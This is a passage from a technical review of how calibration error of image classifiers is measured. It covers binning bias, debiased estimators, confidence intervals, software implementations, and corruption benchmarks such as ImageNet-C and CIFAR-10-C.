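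The floor and the true error add in squares, so the floor hardly affects the estimate for a badly calibrated network. A true error of 20 points with a floor of 4 gives an estimate of 20.4. The floor most distorts comparisons between well-calibrated networks. If one has a true error of 4 points and the other of 2, the estimates with the same floor are about 5.7 and 4.5, so a method that halved the error would seem to have cut it by only a fifth. In Nguyen and O'Connor's comparison of tweet classifiers, which used bins of 5,000, the noise was negligible.

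### Subtracting the noise

Because the size of the bias is known, one can take it off again. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend a correction from meteorology, which they credit to Bröcker and to Ferro and Fricker, both in 2012. It subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin:

$$\text{debiased squared error} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\left[(\hat{q}_i-\hat{p}_i)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)}{|B_i|-1}\right]$$

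Dividing by $|B_i|$ would slightly underestimate the noise, because $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, computed from the measured accuracy $\hat{p}$, is on average only $(|B_i|-1)/|B_i|$ times the true $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $|B_i|-1$ instead corrects this exactly.

Suppose the estimate is 8.5 points and the floor is 4.0. Subtracting the squares gives 72.25 − 16 = 56.25, so the corrected error is the square root, 7.5 points. If the floor is unknown and we know only that the network got 36% of its images right, the floor is at most 4.8 points, so the corrected error lies between 7.0 and 8.5 points, ignoring chance variation.

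The debiased squared error can be negative when the true error is near zero. For a perfectly calibrated network it averages zero, so it is negative on many test sets, where it has no real square root. Replacing negative values with zero is the natural choice, but this brings back a little of the upward bias. When averaging over several test sets, it is therefore better to average the squared values and then take the root.

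Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of images needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to the number of bins for the plain estimate and with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the requirement for the plain estimate and doubles it for the debiased one. The noise in the plain estimate has the same sign in every bin, so it accumulates. After the correction, the remaining noise is positive in some bins and negative in others, so much of it cancels. The proof requires every bin to receive at least half of an equal share of the predictions. Bins with equal numbers of predictions meet this condition, but equal-width bins generally don't.

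Their test used a VGG-16 network, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. They set aside 3,000 test images to recalibrate the network and round its outputs to 10 or 100 values per class. They then drew a thousand samples at each of several sizes from the other 7,000 images and compared both estimates with the squared error on all 7,000. The debiased estimate came closer, especially with small samples or many bins. The experiment measured the error for each class rather than for the top prediction, but the argument about noise applies to both.

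### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Large bins have little noise, but they bias the estimate downward because opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have 80% confidence and are right 86% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 92% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 89%, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated error, even though the network is underconfident by six points in the first half and overconfident by six points in the second.

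Kumar and colleagues proved that, without sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also showed that for any choice of bins, they can construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their construction, the network's confidence is too high on half of each bin and too low on the other half. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but no finite set of bins can rule it out without some assumption about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence.

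"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" tested whether binning underestimates calibration error on ImageNet, using a VGG16 network with 64.3% accuracy. It used 20,000 images to fit a smooth correction curve to the network's confidence (Platt scaling), 5,000 to choose bins of equal size, and 25,000 to measure the error. The RMS calibration error was about 2 percentage points with 15 bins and rose with more bins. The paper concluded that the real error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

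A rise of this kind is not proof by itself, because splitting the data more finely also adds noise. With 25,000 images, noise alone could produce a measured error as high as 3.0 points for a network of that accuracy when using 100 bins, compared with 1.2 points when using 15. The comparison supports the conclusion only to the extent that it accounts for this noise. The theorem about binning is better established than the size of the effect in this case.

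In a footnote, Nguyen and O'Connor call the fair choice of bin size "a major unsolved issue". Bins that are too large make calibration look better than it is, and bins that are too small make it look worse. With 100 predictions per bin and a test set of 10,000 or more, most bins are narrow, so the errors reported in AugMix and the papers that follow it are probably biased upward more than downward.

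### Simulations with a known answer

The true calibration error on real photographs is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) instead simulated networks whose true error they could calculate. They started from the outputs of ten real networks, covering four convolutional architectures and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). To each network's outputs they fitted a smooth distribution of confidences and a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence, which together determine the true error. Roelofs and colleagues then used these fits to generate 1,000 test sets of artificial predictions at each size. An estimator's bias is its average over these sets minus the true error. They used squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the results apply directly to the RMS error.

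Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width for every binned estimator and on all three datasets. The difference was largest on the two CIFAR sets, where most confidences are close to 1.

Equal-width bins can make the estimate noisier than bins of equal size. A bin's weight is $|B|/N$ and the variance of its accuracy is $a(1-a)/|B|$, so it adds $a(1-a)/N$ to the squared estimate, whatever its size. An equal-width bin with five uncertain predictions therefore adds more noise than the top bin with thousands of near-certain ones. For a calibrated network with a refinement of 0.04 on 10,000 images, the floor is about 0.8 points with 15 bins of equal size. With 15 bins of equal width, it rises to about 1.6, provided the network uses the whole range of confidence from 10% upwards.

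Roelofs and colleagues also found that no single number of bins is best, because the least biased number grows with the test set and depends on the curves being measured. Their estimator, ECE-sweep, chooses the number from the data. It starts with two bins of equal size and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number. The reasoning is that a sensible network should be right at least as often when it is more confident, so a fall suggests that the bins have become small enough to pick up noise.

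Across datasets, networks and sample sizes, ECE-sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-size bins (the unit is presumably percentage points). For perfectly calibrated networks, however, the debiased estimator had the lower bias. Roelofs and colleagues say that the choice between the two to some degree matters little, since both outperform the usual 15 equal-width bins. An estimator that replaces bins with a smooth weighting of neighbours did best under perfect calibration but had by far the largest bias in the realistic simulations.

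The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used both estimates to pick from three methods, then compared each pick with the best method according to their fitted curves. The picks based on ECE-sweep matched for seven networks, and those based on the usual estimate matched for three.

For corrupted images, the debiased estimator seems safer than ECE-sweep. ECE-sweep depends on accuracy rising with confidence, and the argument for that assumes that test images resemble the training images. Noise or fog might well push some images into a wrong class with very high confidence, so that accuracy falls at the top of the confidence scale. ECE-sweep would treat this drop as chance variation, merge the bins and hide part of the calibration error. This objection is tentative because the simulations did not include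 corrupted images. They also concentrated on skewed confidences, and corruption usually makes confidences more spread out.

Roelofs and colleagues also used a simulation to find how much data a test for miscalibration needs. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and counted how often the test missed a miscalibrated network. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 images, even with ECE-sweep. With fewer than 500 images, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a calibration error of one or two points on a single corruption is near the limit of what the test can detect.

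### Confidence intervals

Nguyen and O'Connor report each calibration error with a 95% interval, which they obtain by simulation. For each bin, they draw a new accuracy from a normal distribution with the measured accuracy $\hat{p}_i$ as its mean and $\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)/|B_i|$ as its variance, and clip it to $[0, 1]$. They then compute the calibration error from the new accuracies. They repeat this procedure 10,000 times. The interval is the mean of the simulated errors plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

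The measured accuracies already contain chance errors, and the simulation adds new ones. The expected squared gap is $g^2 + a(1-a)/\beta$ before the simulation and roughly $g^2 + 2a(1-a)/\beta$ after it. The interval is therefore centered above both the true error and the measured error.

The shift is serious when bins are small. Suppose the network with a true error of 7.5 points, a floor of 4.0 and an estimate of 8.5 was tested on 10,000 images in 100 bins. The simulated errors average the root of 72.25 + 16, about 9.4 points, and the interval runs from about 8.6 to 10.1, which excludes both the true error and the estimate. Adding test images while keeping the bin size fixed would narrow the interval without moving its center, leaving both values further outside it. In Nguyen and O'Connor's experiments, which had 5,000 predictions per bin, the noise added by the simulation was as harmless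 as the sampling noise already in the estimate.

The bootstrap, which resamples the test images themselves, has the same defect. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 such resamples for the intervals in their ImageNet experiment. Applying the debiased formula to each resample removes only one of the two sources of noise, so the results cluster around the uncorrected estimate of 8.5.

A simple fix is to use the simulation only to estimate the spread. In the example, the simulated squared errors have a standard deviation of about 7.2 squared points. Placing 1.96 times that on either side of the debiased value of 56.25 and taking square roots gives an interval from about 6.5 to 8.4 points, which contains the true 7.5. Resampling can show how much an estimate varies but not how far off it is on average, so Roelofs and colleagues studied this bias by simulation and left variance to the appendix.

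### What the software computes

Different packages may give different values of "RMS calibration error" for the same predictions. According to its *Calibration Error* documentation, TorchMetrics, a Python library of evaluation measures, uses 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1 by default. It also takes absolute gaps by default, which gives the ECE. The option `norm='l2'` squares the gaps instead and returns the RMS error. PyHealth, a library for medical data, defaults to 20 bins for the ECE and leaves adaptive binning off.

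The TorchMetrics page includes an example small enough to check by hand. Four predictions have confidences of 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, and the last two are correct. With three equal-width bins, the first three predictions fall in the middle bin, which has a mean confidence of 0.567 and an accuracy of one third. The last is alone in the top bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.233 and 0.1, and the RMS error is 0.208. With all four predictions in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.65, the accuracy is 0.5 and the error, also correctly computed, is 0.15.

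The pytorch-ood package is mainly for detecting images unlike the training data. Its function, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, instead sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts them into bins of 100. Any remainder goes into the last bin, as in Nguyen and O'Connor's procedure. But the loop that adds up the squared gaps stops before the last bin, so it leaves out the most confident predictions, even though the function still counts them in the total it divides by.

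On a large test set the effect is small. With 10,000 images, the function omits 100 predictions, or 1%. If the network is overconfident by 20 points on those, an estimate that should be 8.5 comes out as 8.3. With 250 images there are two bins, and the function omits the larger one, which has 150 predictions. With 100 to 199 images there is only one bin, so the loop never runs and the function returns zero for any network. The omitted predictions are also the ones a clinic with a high threshold would accept without review.

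According to a comment in the code, the implementation comes from one of Hendrycks's public repositories. The omission is certain only for pytorch-ood, and other scoring scripts may or may not have it. A quick check is to score 150 predictions that are all wrong and all have 100% confidence. The result should be 100 points.

Kumar and colleagues put their methods, including debiasing, into a Python library, *uncertainty-calibration 0.1.4*, which can measure a calibration error in a single line of code. Whichever package a paper uses, readers can interpret the reported error only if the paper gives the type of bin, the bin size or number of bins, and the size of the test set.

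### Measures without bins

Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing bins. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* uses running totals. The method sorts the predictions from lowest to highest confidence and adds up the differences between outcome and confidence in that order. For a calibrated network, the differences average out and the graph of the total stays nearly flat. Where the network is overconfident, the graph slopes downwards, and the steepness of the slope is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The summary number is how far the graph strays from zero. The argument for this method is that binning and smoothing always trade statistical certainty against fine detail, while a running total does not.

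A related measure, which Roelofs and colleagues credit to Gupta and others (2020), is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two distributions differ. It takes the largest difference between the cumulative curves for confidence and accuracy. Another family, kernel calibration error, compares predictions in pairs and weights each pair by how similar the predictions are. A JuliaHub package with Python and R interfaces computes both kernel calibration error and the ECE.

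*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) keeps the bins but chooses them using a criterion for the best set. It uses a statistical test to judge how far a model's predictions differ from the frequencies in the data. The measure is designed for two-class classifiers, but whether a prediction is right or wrong is also a two-class problem, so in principle the measure could be used for the top prediction of an image classifier.

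These measure different quantities on different scales, so none is simply a better estimate of the RMS calibration error, and a small value on one cannot be converted into points on another. A running total can cancel some errors that the RMS error counts. For example, overconfidence at 80% may bring the graph back to zero after underconfidence at 60%. A measure based only on the graph's endpoint would miss both errors, but the largest excursion along the way would still reflect them. For comparing a new network with published RMS figures on corrupted images, the practical course is to report both the usual estimate with β = 100 and the debiased one.

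## Corruption test suites and how calibration is scored on them

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collections of corrupted test images. ImageNet-C contains altered copies of the ImageNet validation photographs, and CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain altered copies of the CIFAR test images. The collections were built to measure classification error, and the paper set exact rules for doing so. Other researchers later used the same images to measure calibration, but the conventions for that are much looser.

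### Building the suites

The standard suite has 15 types of corruption in four groups. Each group also has one extra type, which researchers can use to tune a method before testing it on the standard 15.

| Group | Standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
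| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions, and every test image appears once in each. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 15-type version of CIFAR-10-C has 750,000. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images yield 3.75 million corrupted images.

Papers report results on 15 corruption types if they use only the standard set, 16 if they add one extra type, and 19 if they add all four. Each group's share of the types stays almost the same (blur is 4 of 15, or 5 of 19), but the averages can still differ if the extra types are easier or harder than the rest. Tuning a method on the extra types and then including them in the test is a bigger problem.

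Gaussian noise, which occurs in photographs taken in poor light, is the simplest corruption to generate. A program draws a random number from a normal distribution for every colour value of every pixel and adds it to that value. Higher severities use a larger standard deviation. For motion blur, the program replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels along a short line. This has much the same effect as overlaying several slightly shifted copies of the picture.

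The fog corruption uses the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid with a cloudy pattern, starting from values at the four corners. The algorithm sets the centre of the square to the average of the corners plus a random offset, treats the midpoints of the edges in a similar way, and repeats this on progressively smaller squares with smaller offsets. The program then blends the pattern into the photograph. Each photograph gets its own pattern, because real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength.

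Corruption types do not share a common severity scale. For example, fog at severity 3 usually hides more of the object than brightness at severity 3. Within one type, the levels can range from barely visible damage to images that are hard to recognise.

Two papers that report results on ImageNet-C may not have used identical pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their Gaussian noise images also contain a little JPEG damage. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) applied the corruptions in memory and noted that this can change results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. A reimplementation described in MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* handles images of any size, and its developers rewrote motion blur and snow to avoid a library that runs only on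 Linux.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

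and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65% of foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The sums are 220 and 350, so the corruption error for fog is 63%.

A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, so its error rate on corrupted images was on average about three quarters of AlexNet's. On clean images, its error rate was only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result. The ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came from better general accuracy.

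On the CIFAR suites, researchers average the 75 error rates without dividing them by AlexNet's. They don't divide calibration errors by AlexNet's on any suite, because the RMS calibration error already has a natural unit, percentage points of probability, and dividing could produce absurd results. If AlexNet were off by only 1 point on one corruption, a network off by 4 points would score 400%, while on a corruption where AlexNet was off by 40 points, a network off by 20 would score 50%. Without the division, however, corruptions on which every network is badly calibrated weigh most in the average.

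Even the mCE is hard to compare between papers. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training and a clean error of 23.9% has an mCE of 76.7% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, 80.6% in the AugMix paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, and 78.2% in *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a training method that mixes fractals and similar pictures into the training images. Differences in training or image preparation could explain the spread. The 3.9-point range is larger than the 2.2-point improvement that Hendrycks and Dietterich got by adjusting the contrast of every image before classification. A new method therefore needs a baseline from the same paper, and the same precaution makes sense for calibration error.

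### Keeping test corruptions out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich do not want networks to be trained on the test corruptions. They cite Vasiljevic and others (2016), who found that fine-tuning on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds. A network trained on the suite's corruptions would therefore look more robust than it was. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training but do not ban it, and they ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring.

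Hendrycks and colleagues took AugMix's image operations from AutoAugment, a method that searches for good combinations of such operations. They removed the ones that overlap with the test corruptions, which were contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image), and they used no noise or blur. They also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment before comparing it with AugMix. Another rival, Patch Gaussian, adds Gaussian noise, which is also a test corruption, to square patches of the training images, so they tested a version with uniform noise instead.

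AugMix is still allowed to rotate and shift images because ImageNet-C contains neither operation. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticises ImageNet-C for lacking rotations, shifts and occlusions, and proposes a benchmark meant to be closer to real applications.

The same rule should apply to recalibration, because a researcher who fits a temperature on foggy images and then measures calibration on fog has tuned on the corruption being tested.

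### Training operations that resemble the test

Removing identical operations may not be enough. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one simple operation each, overlaying several randomly altered copies of each image, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. The networks trained with geometric operations such as shifts did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did not. Overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look blurred, so the networks trained with shifts had in effect trained on something close to motion blur.

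To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary images. For an operation $t$, they computed how much it changes the values in the network's last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. Call this average change $f(t)$. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \bigr\rVert$$

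where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the method's operations and $\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]$ is the average over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest training operation counts, because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

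They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. The rank correlation between the distance and the classification error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness.

If resemblance explains part of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built two new suites, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar (written with a bar over the last C). They prepared 30 new corruptions, among them warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and kept the ten least similar to the original suite. They also required an ordinarily trained network to have about the same average error on the old and new suites, and they fixed the procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation method. These are some of the classification errors, in percent:

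| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |

(The paper prints 5.9 points as AugMix's increase on CIFAR, but its own error rates give 4.9.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian improve on ordinary training by 8.9 and 8.8 points respectively on ImageNet-C, but by only 5.3 and 1.1 points on the new suite. Patch Gaussian's drop is less interesting because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the method breaks the no-overlap rule. AugMix was designed to follow the rule and still lost two fifths of its advantage.

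Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness, and three of them had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new suite is not simply harder. But the results depend on which ten corruptions it includes. Without two of them, a kind of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment (57.3% error) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) were barely better than ordinary training (57.4%), and AugMix had an error of 54.3%.

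Mintun and colleagues therefore suggest treating the corruptions as a very small dataset. A method "trains" on about ten image operations and the benchmark "tests" it on 15 corruptions, so tuning should use a separate set of dissimilar corruptions. They consider the four extra types in ImageNet-C too similar to the standard ones for this purpose.

Hendrycks and colleagues report RMS calibration errors on both ImageNet suites in the PixMix paper, and these follow a different pattern from the accuracy results. Their ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 12.0% on ImageNet-C and 20.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, even though the two suites are about equally hard to classify. AugMix, run without one part of its training loss, lowered the calibration error by 23% on ImageNet-C and by 28% on ImageNet-C-bar, so its calibration gain did not shrink on unfamiliar corruptions as its accuracy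 gain had. Across the eight training methods in the table, the rank correlation between the two suites' calibration errors is 0.95. This evidence is limited to a single architecture, but it gives no sign that similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions inflates calibration results as it does accuracy.

### From 75 conditions to one number

Testing a network on CIFAR-10-C produces 750,000 pairs of confidence and correctness, which most results tables summarize in one number. One method pools the predictions, sorts them together and computes a single RMS error. Another computes an RMS error for each of the 75 conditions and averages the results, either directly or as the root of their mean square.

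Pooling images from different corruptions can hide calibration errors. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.7 on every image, an accuracy of 0.9 under one corruption and an accuracy of 0.5 under another. If the two sets are the same size, the pooled accuracy is 0.7 and the pooled error is zero, even though the error under each corruption is 0.2.

In general, let $g_k(c)$ be the gap between accuracy and confidence at confidence $c$ under condition $k$, and let $w_k(c)$ be the share of predictions at that confidence that come from condition $k$. The pooled gap is a weighted average of the separate gaps, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares:

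$$\Bigl(\sum_k w_k(c)\, g_k(c)\Bigr)^2 \le \sum_k w_k(c)\, g_k(c)^2$$

Averaging both sides over all confidences gives the squared pooled error on the left and the mean of the squared per-condition errors on the right. Apart from sampling noise, the pooled error can therefore never exceed the root mean square of the separate errors. It can be above or below their plain average. Here are two corruptions with constant gaps of 5 and 25 points and equal numbers of images:

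| Situation | Plain average | Root mean square | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence, overconfident on both | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Same confidence, overconfident on one and underconfident on the other | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| No confidence values in common | 15 | 18 | 18 |

The same network could thus get 10, 15 or 18 points, depending on a step that papers often leave out.

The order matters less when the error is similar across conditions. The square of the root mean square equals the square of the average plus the variance across conditions, so with an average of 15 points, a standard deviation of 10 gives a root mean square of 18.0, and a standard deviation of 5 gives 15.8. If a paper reports the standard deviation over the 75 conditions, readers can convert between the average and the root mean square. They can't recover the pooled figure this way, because it also depends on the direction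 of the gaps and the confidences at which they occur.

Pooling gives the appropriate calibration error for a user who meets all 75 conditions equally often and doesn't know which one an image comes from. But the clinic with the worn scanner sees only images blurred in about the same way, and a model's underconfidence on foggy photographs does nothing to correct its overconfidence on blurred ones. For most practical questions, the separate errors for each condition are more informative.

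Hendrycks and colleagues do not say in the AugMix paper which order they used. Their formula covers a single set of predictions, and their CIFAR-10-C table has one RMS error per network. On ImageNet-C they plot the error against severity, so each point still combines 15 corruptions. The PixMix paper's definition of the measure mentions adaptive binning but not the order. According to the instructions for the *PixMix* code (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2022), the scripts `cifar.py` and `imagenet.py` evaluate networks on corrupted images, so they are the place to start when reproducing the numbers. Comparisons within one of these tables are safe as long as every row was scored in the same way, but a difference of a few points between papers may come from the order alone.

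Error bars that treat the 750,000 predictions as independent will be too narrow, because the predictions come from only 10,000 photographs, and a photograph that is hard to classify in fog is probably hard in snow as well. Resampling whole photographs, each with its 75 versions, avoids this. But if the aim is to predict calibration on a corruption outside the suite, the number of corruption types limits precision. If the calibration errors of the 15 types have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is about 2.6 points, however many images there are. Even that is optimistic, because the 15 types are not a random sample of all possible corruptions.

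### What a full report should contain

Evaluation starts with accuracy and calibration error on clean images. Corruption does not always make calibration worse. In the AugMix paper, the networks trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had a higher average RMS calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-10-C.

The report should then give the errors by severity and by corruption. An average over severities can combine underconfidence on mild corruption with overconfidence on strong corruption, so the report should also include the sign of each gap, or at least mean confidence next to accuracy. A table with 15 rows and five columns can hold all of this and fits in an appendix.

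The report should include the bins, the size of the test set, the number of corruption types, the order of pooling and averaging, and whether the images came from the published files or were generated with new code.

The choice of measure and bins can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* compared recalibration methods on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that their ranking changed drastically with the calibration measure. Squared gaps gave more consistent rankings than absolute gaps, and adaptive bins made the rankings more stable when the number of bins varied. Both results support using the RMS version with adaptive bins, though the datasets were clean.

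### Artificial and natural damage

It is still unclear whether a network's performance on artificial corruptions, such as simulated fog, predicts its performance on real ones. Mintun and colleagues cite two papers that compared the two and reached conflicting conclusions, one by Hendrycks, Basart and others and one by Taori and others. The PixMix paper cites the first for the view that ImageNet-C tracks robustness on some real-world shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because performance carries over if the network represents the artificial and real corruptions similarly, and the two papers used different collections of each. They did not test this explanation. It also concerns classification error, so we could infer little about calibration from it even if it were correct.

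The effect of corruption on calibration is hard to study with naturally degraded photographs, because collections of them usually contain no clean version of the same picture. Blurred pictures from the internet may also show different objects than the clean pictures do, or the same objects from odd angles, so a rise in calibration error could come from these differences rather than the blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world, but the mCE weights every type equally. A phone camera probably produces far more motion blur and JPEG damage than frost. The average over a suite therefore does not estimate the calibration error for any particular camera, even if each artificial corruption is perfectly realistic. Someone who knows how often a camera produces each corruption can reweight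 the separate errors if the paper reports them.

The PixMix paper also reports calibration on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an RMS calibration error of 12.0% on ImageNet-C and 19.7% on ImageNet-R. With Mixup, the error was 7.3% on ImageNet-C and 44.6% on ImageNet-R. Across the eight training methods, the rank correlation between errors on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R is 0.24, compared with 0.95 between the two artificial suites. A model can therefore have a low calibration error on artificial corruptions and a very high one on another kind of shift. Renditions are not degraded photographs, however, so these results do not show that ImageNet-C fails to predict calibration in real fog.

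Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts in hospital data, but these are mostly changes in equipment and population, not the fog, motion and poor light that the suites imitate. A closer test would be to photograph the same objects through a clean lens and a dirty one, add artificial spatter to the clean pictures, and compare several networks' calibration errors on the dirty-lens pictures and the artificially spattered ones.

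## How calibration degrades as corruption grows

A network's mean confidence and overall accuracy on a set of corrupted images are enough to set a minimum for its RMS calibration error there. Let $C$ be the confidence of a randomly drawn prediction, $a(C)$ the accuracy at that confidence and $A$ the overall accuracy. The signed gap $C - a(C)$ averages to $\mathbb{E}[C] - A$, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

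$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - a(C))^2\bigr]} \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[C] - A\,\bigr|$$

Suppose that corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 70% but its mean confidence only from 97% to 90%. The RMS calibration error is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so its minimum rises from 2 percentage points to 20. The error is exactly 20 points if the network is overconfident by 20 points at every confidence level, and higher otherwise.

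The ECE also can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. The same is true of binned estimates of either error, whatever the bins, because the signed gaps in the bins, weighted by bin size, add up to the overall gap. Small bins therefore inflate the estimates but not the overall gap, which chance moves by only about half a percentage point with 10,000 images. But overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the overall gap, so it can be zero for a badly calibrated network.

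The gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images equals the gap on clean images, plus the fall in accuracy, minus the fall in confidence. In the example this is 2 + 25 − 7 = 20. If the network had been underconfident by 10 points on clean images, the same changes would leave it overconfident by 8, and the minimum possible calibration error would drop from 10 to 8. So a network can look better calibrated on foggy images than on clean ones even if its confidence falls no more in fog than that of other networks.

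Mean overconfidence also cannot exceed the error rate, because mean confidence cannot exceed 100%. It is at most 5 points for a network with 95% accuracy and at most 30 points for one with 70%. Some of the connection between low accuracy and poor calibration therefore follows from this limit.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues say they made the first rigorous large-scale comparison of probability estimates under distribution shift. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 corruptions at five severities, or 80 conditions per dataset. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), which compares its own method with this benchmark, lists 16 types: the standard 15 without motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, plus all four extra types. Ovadia and colleagues probably used the same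 16, rather than the standard 15 plus one.

They compared an ordinary network with six alternatives. Temperature scaling adjusts the network's confidence using one number fitted on clean held-out images. The ensemble averages the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random units in both training and testing, and averages the predictions from 128 passes. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution over values for each weight instead of a single value. The last two alternatives apply dropout and SVI only to the final layer, so they need less computation.

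Ovadia and colleagues computed the ECE separately for each of the 80 conditions. These are the quartiles over the conditions, in percentage points:

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
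| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| SVI | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as severity increased. The ensemble's advantage was in the hard conditions, where its upper-quartile ECE was less than two fifths of the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and about a third on ImageNet. In the easier conditions, dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile on both datasets and at the median on CIFAR-10.

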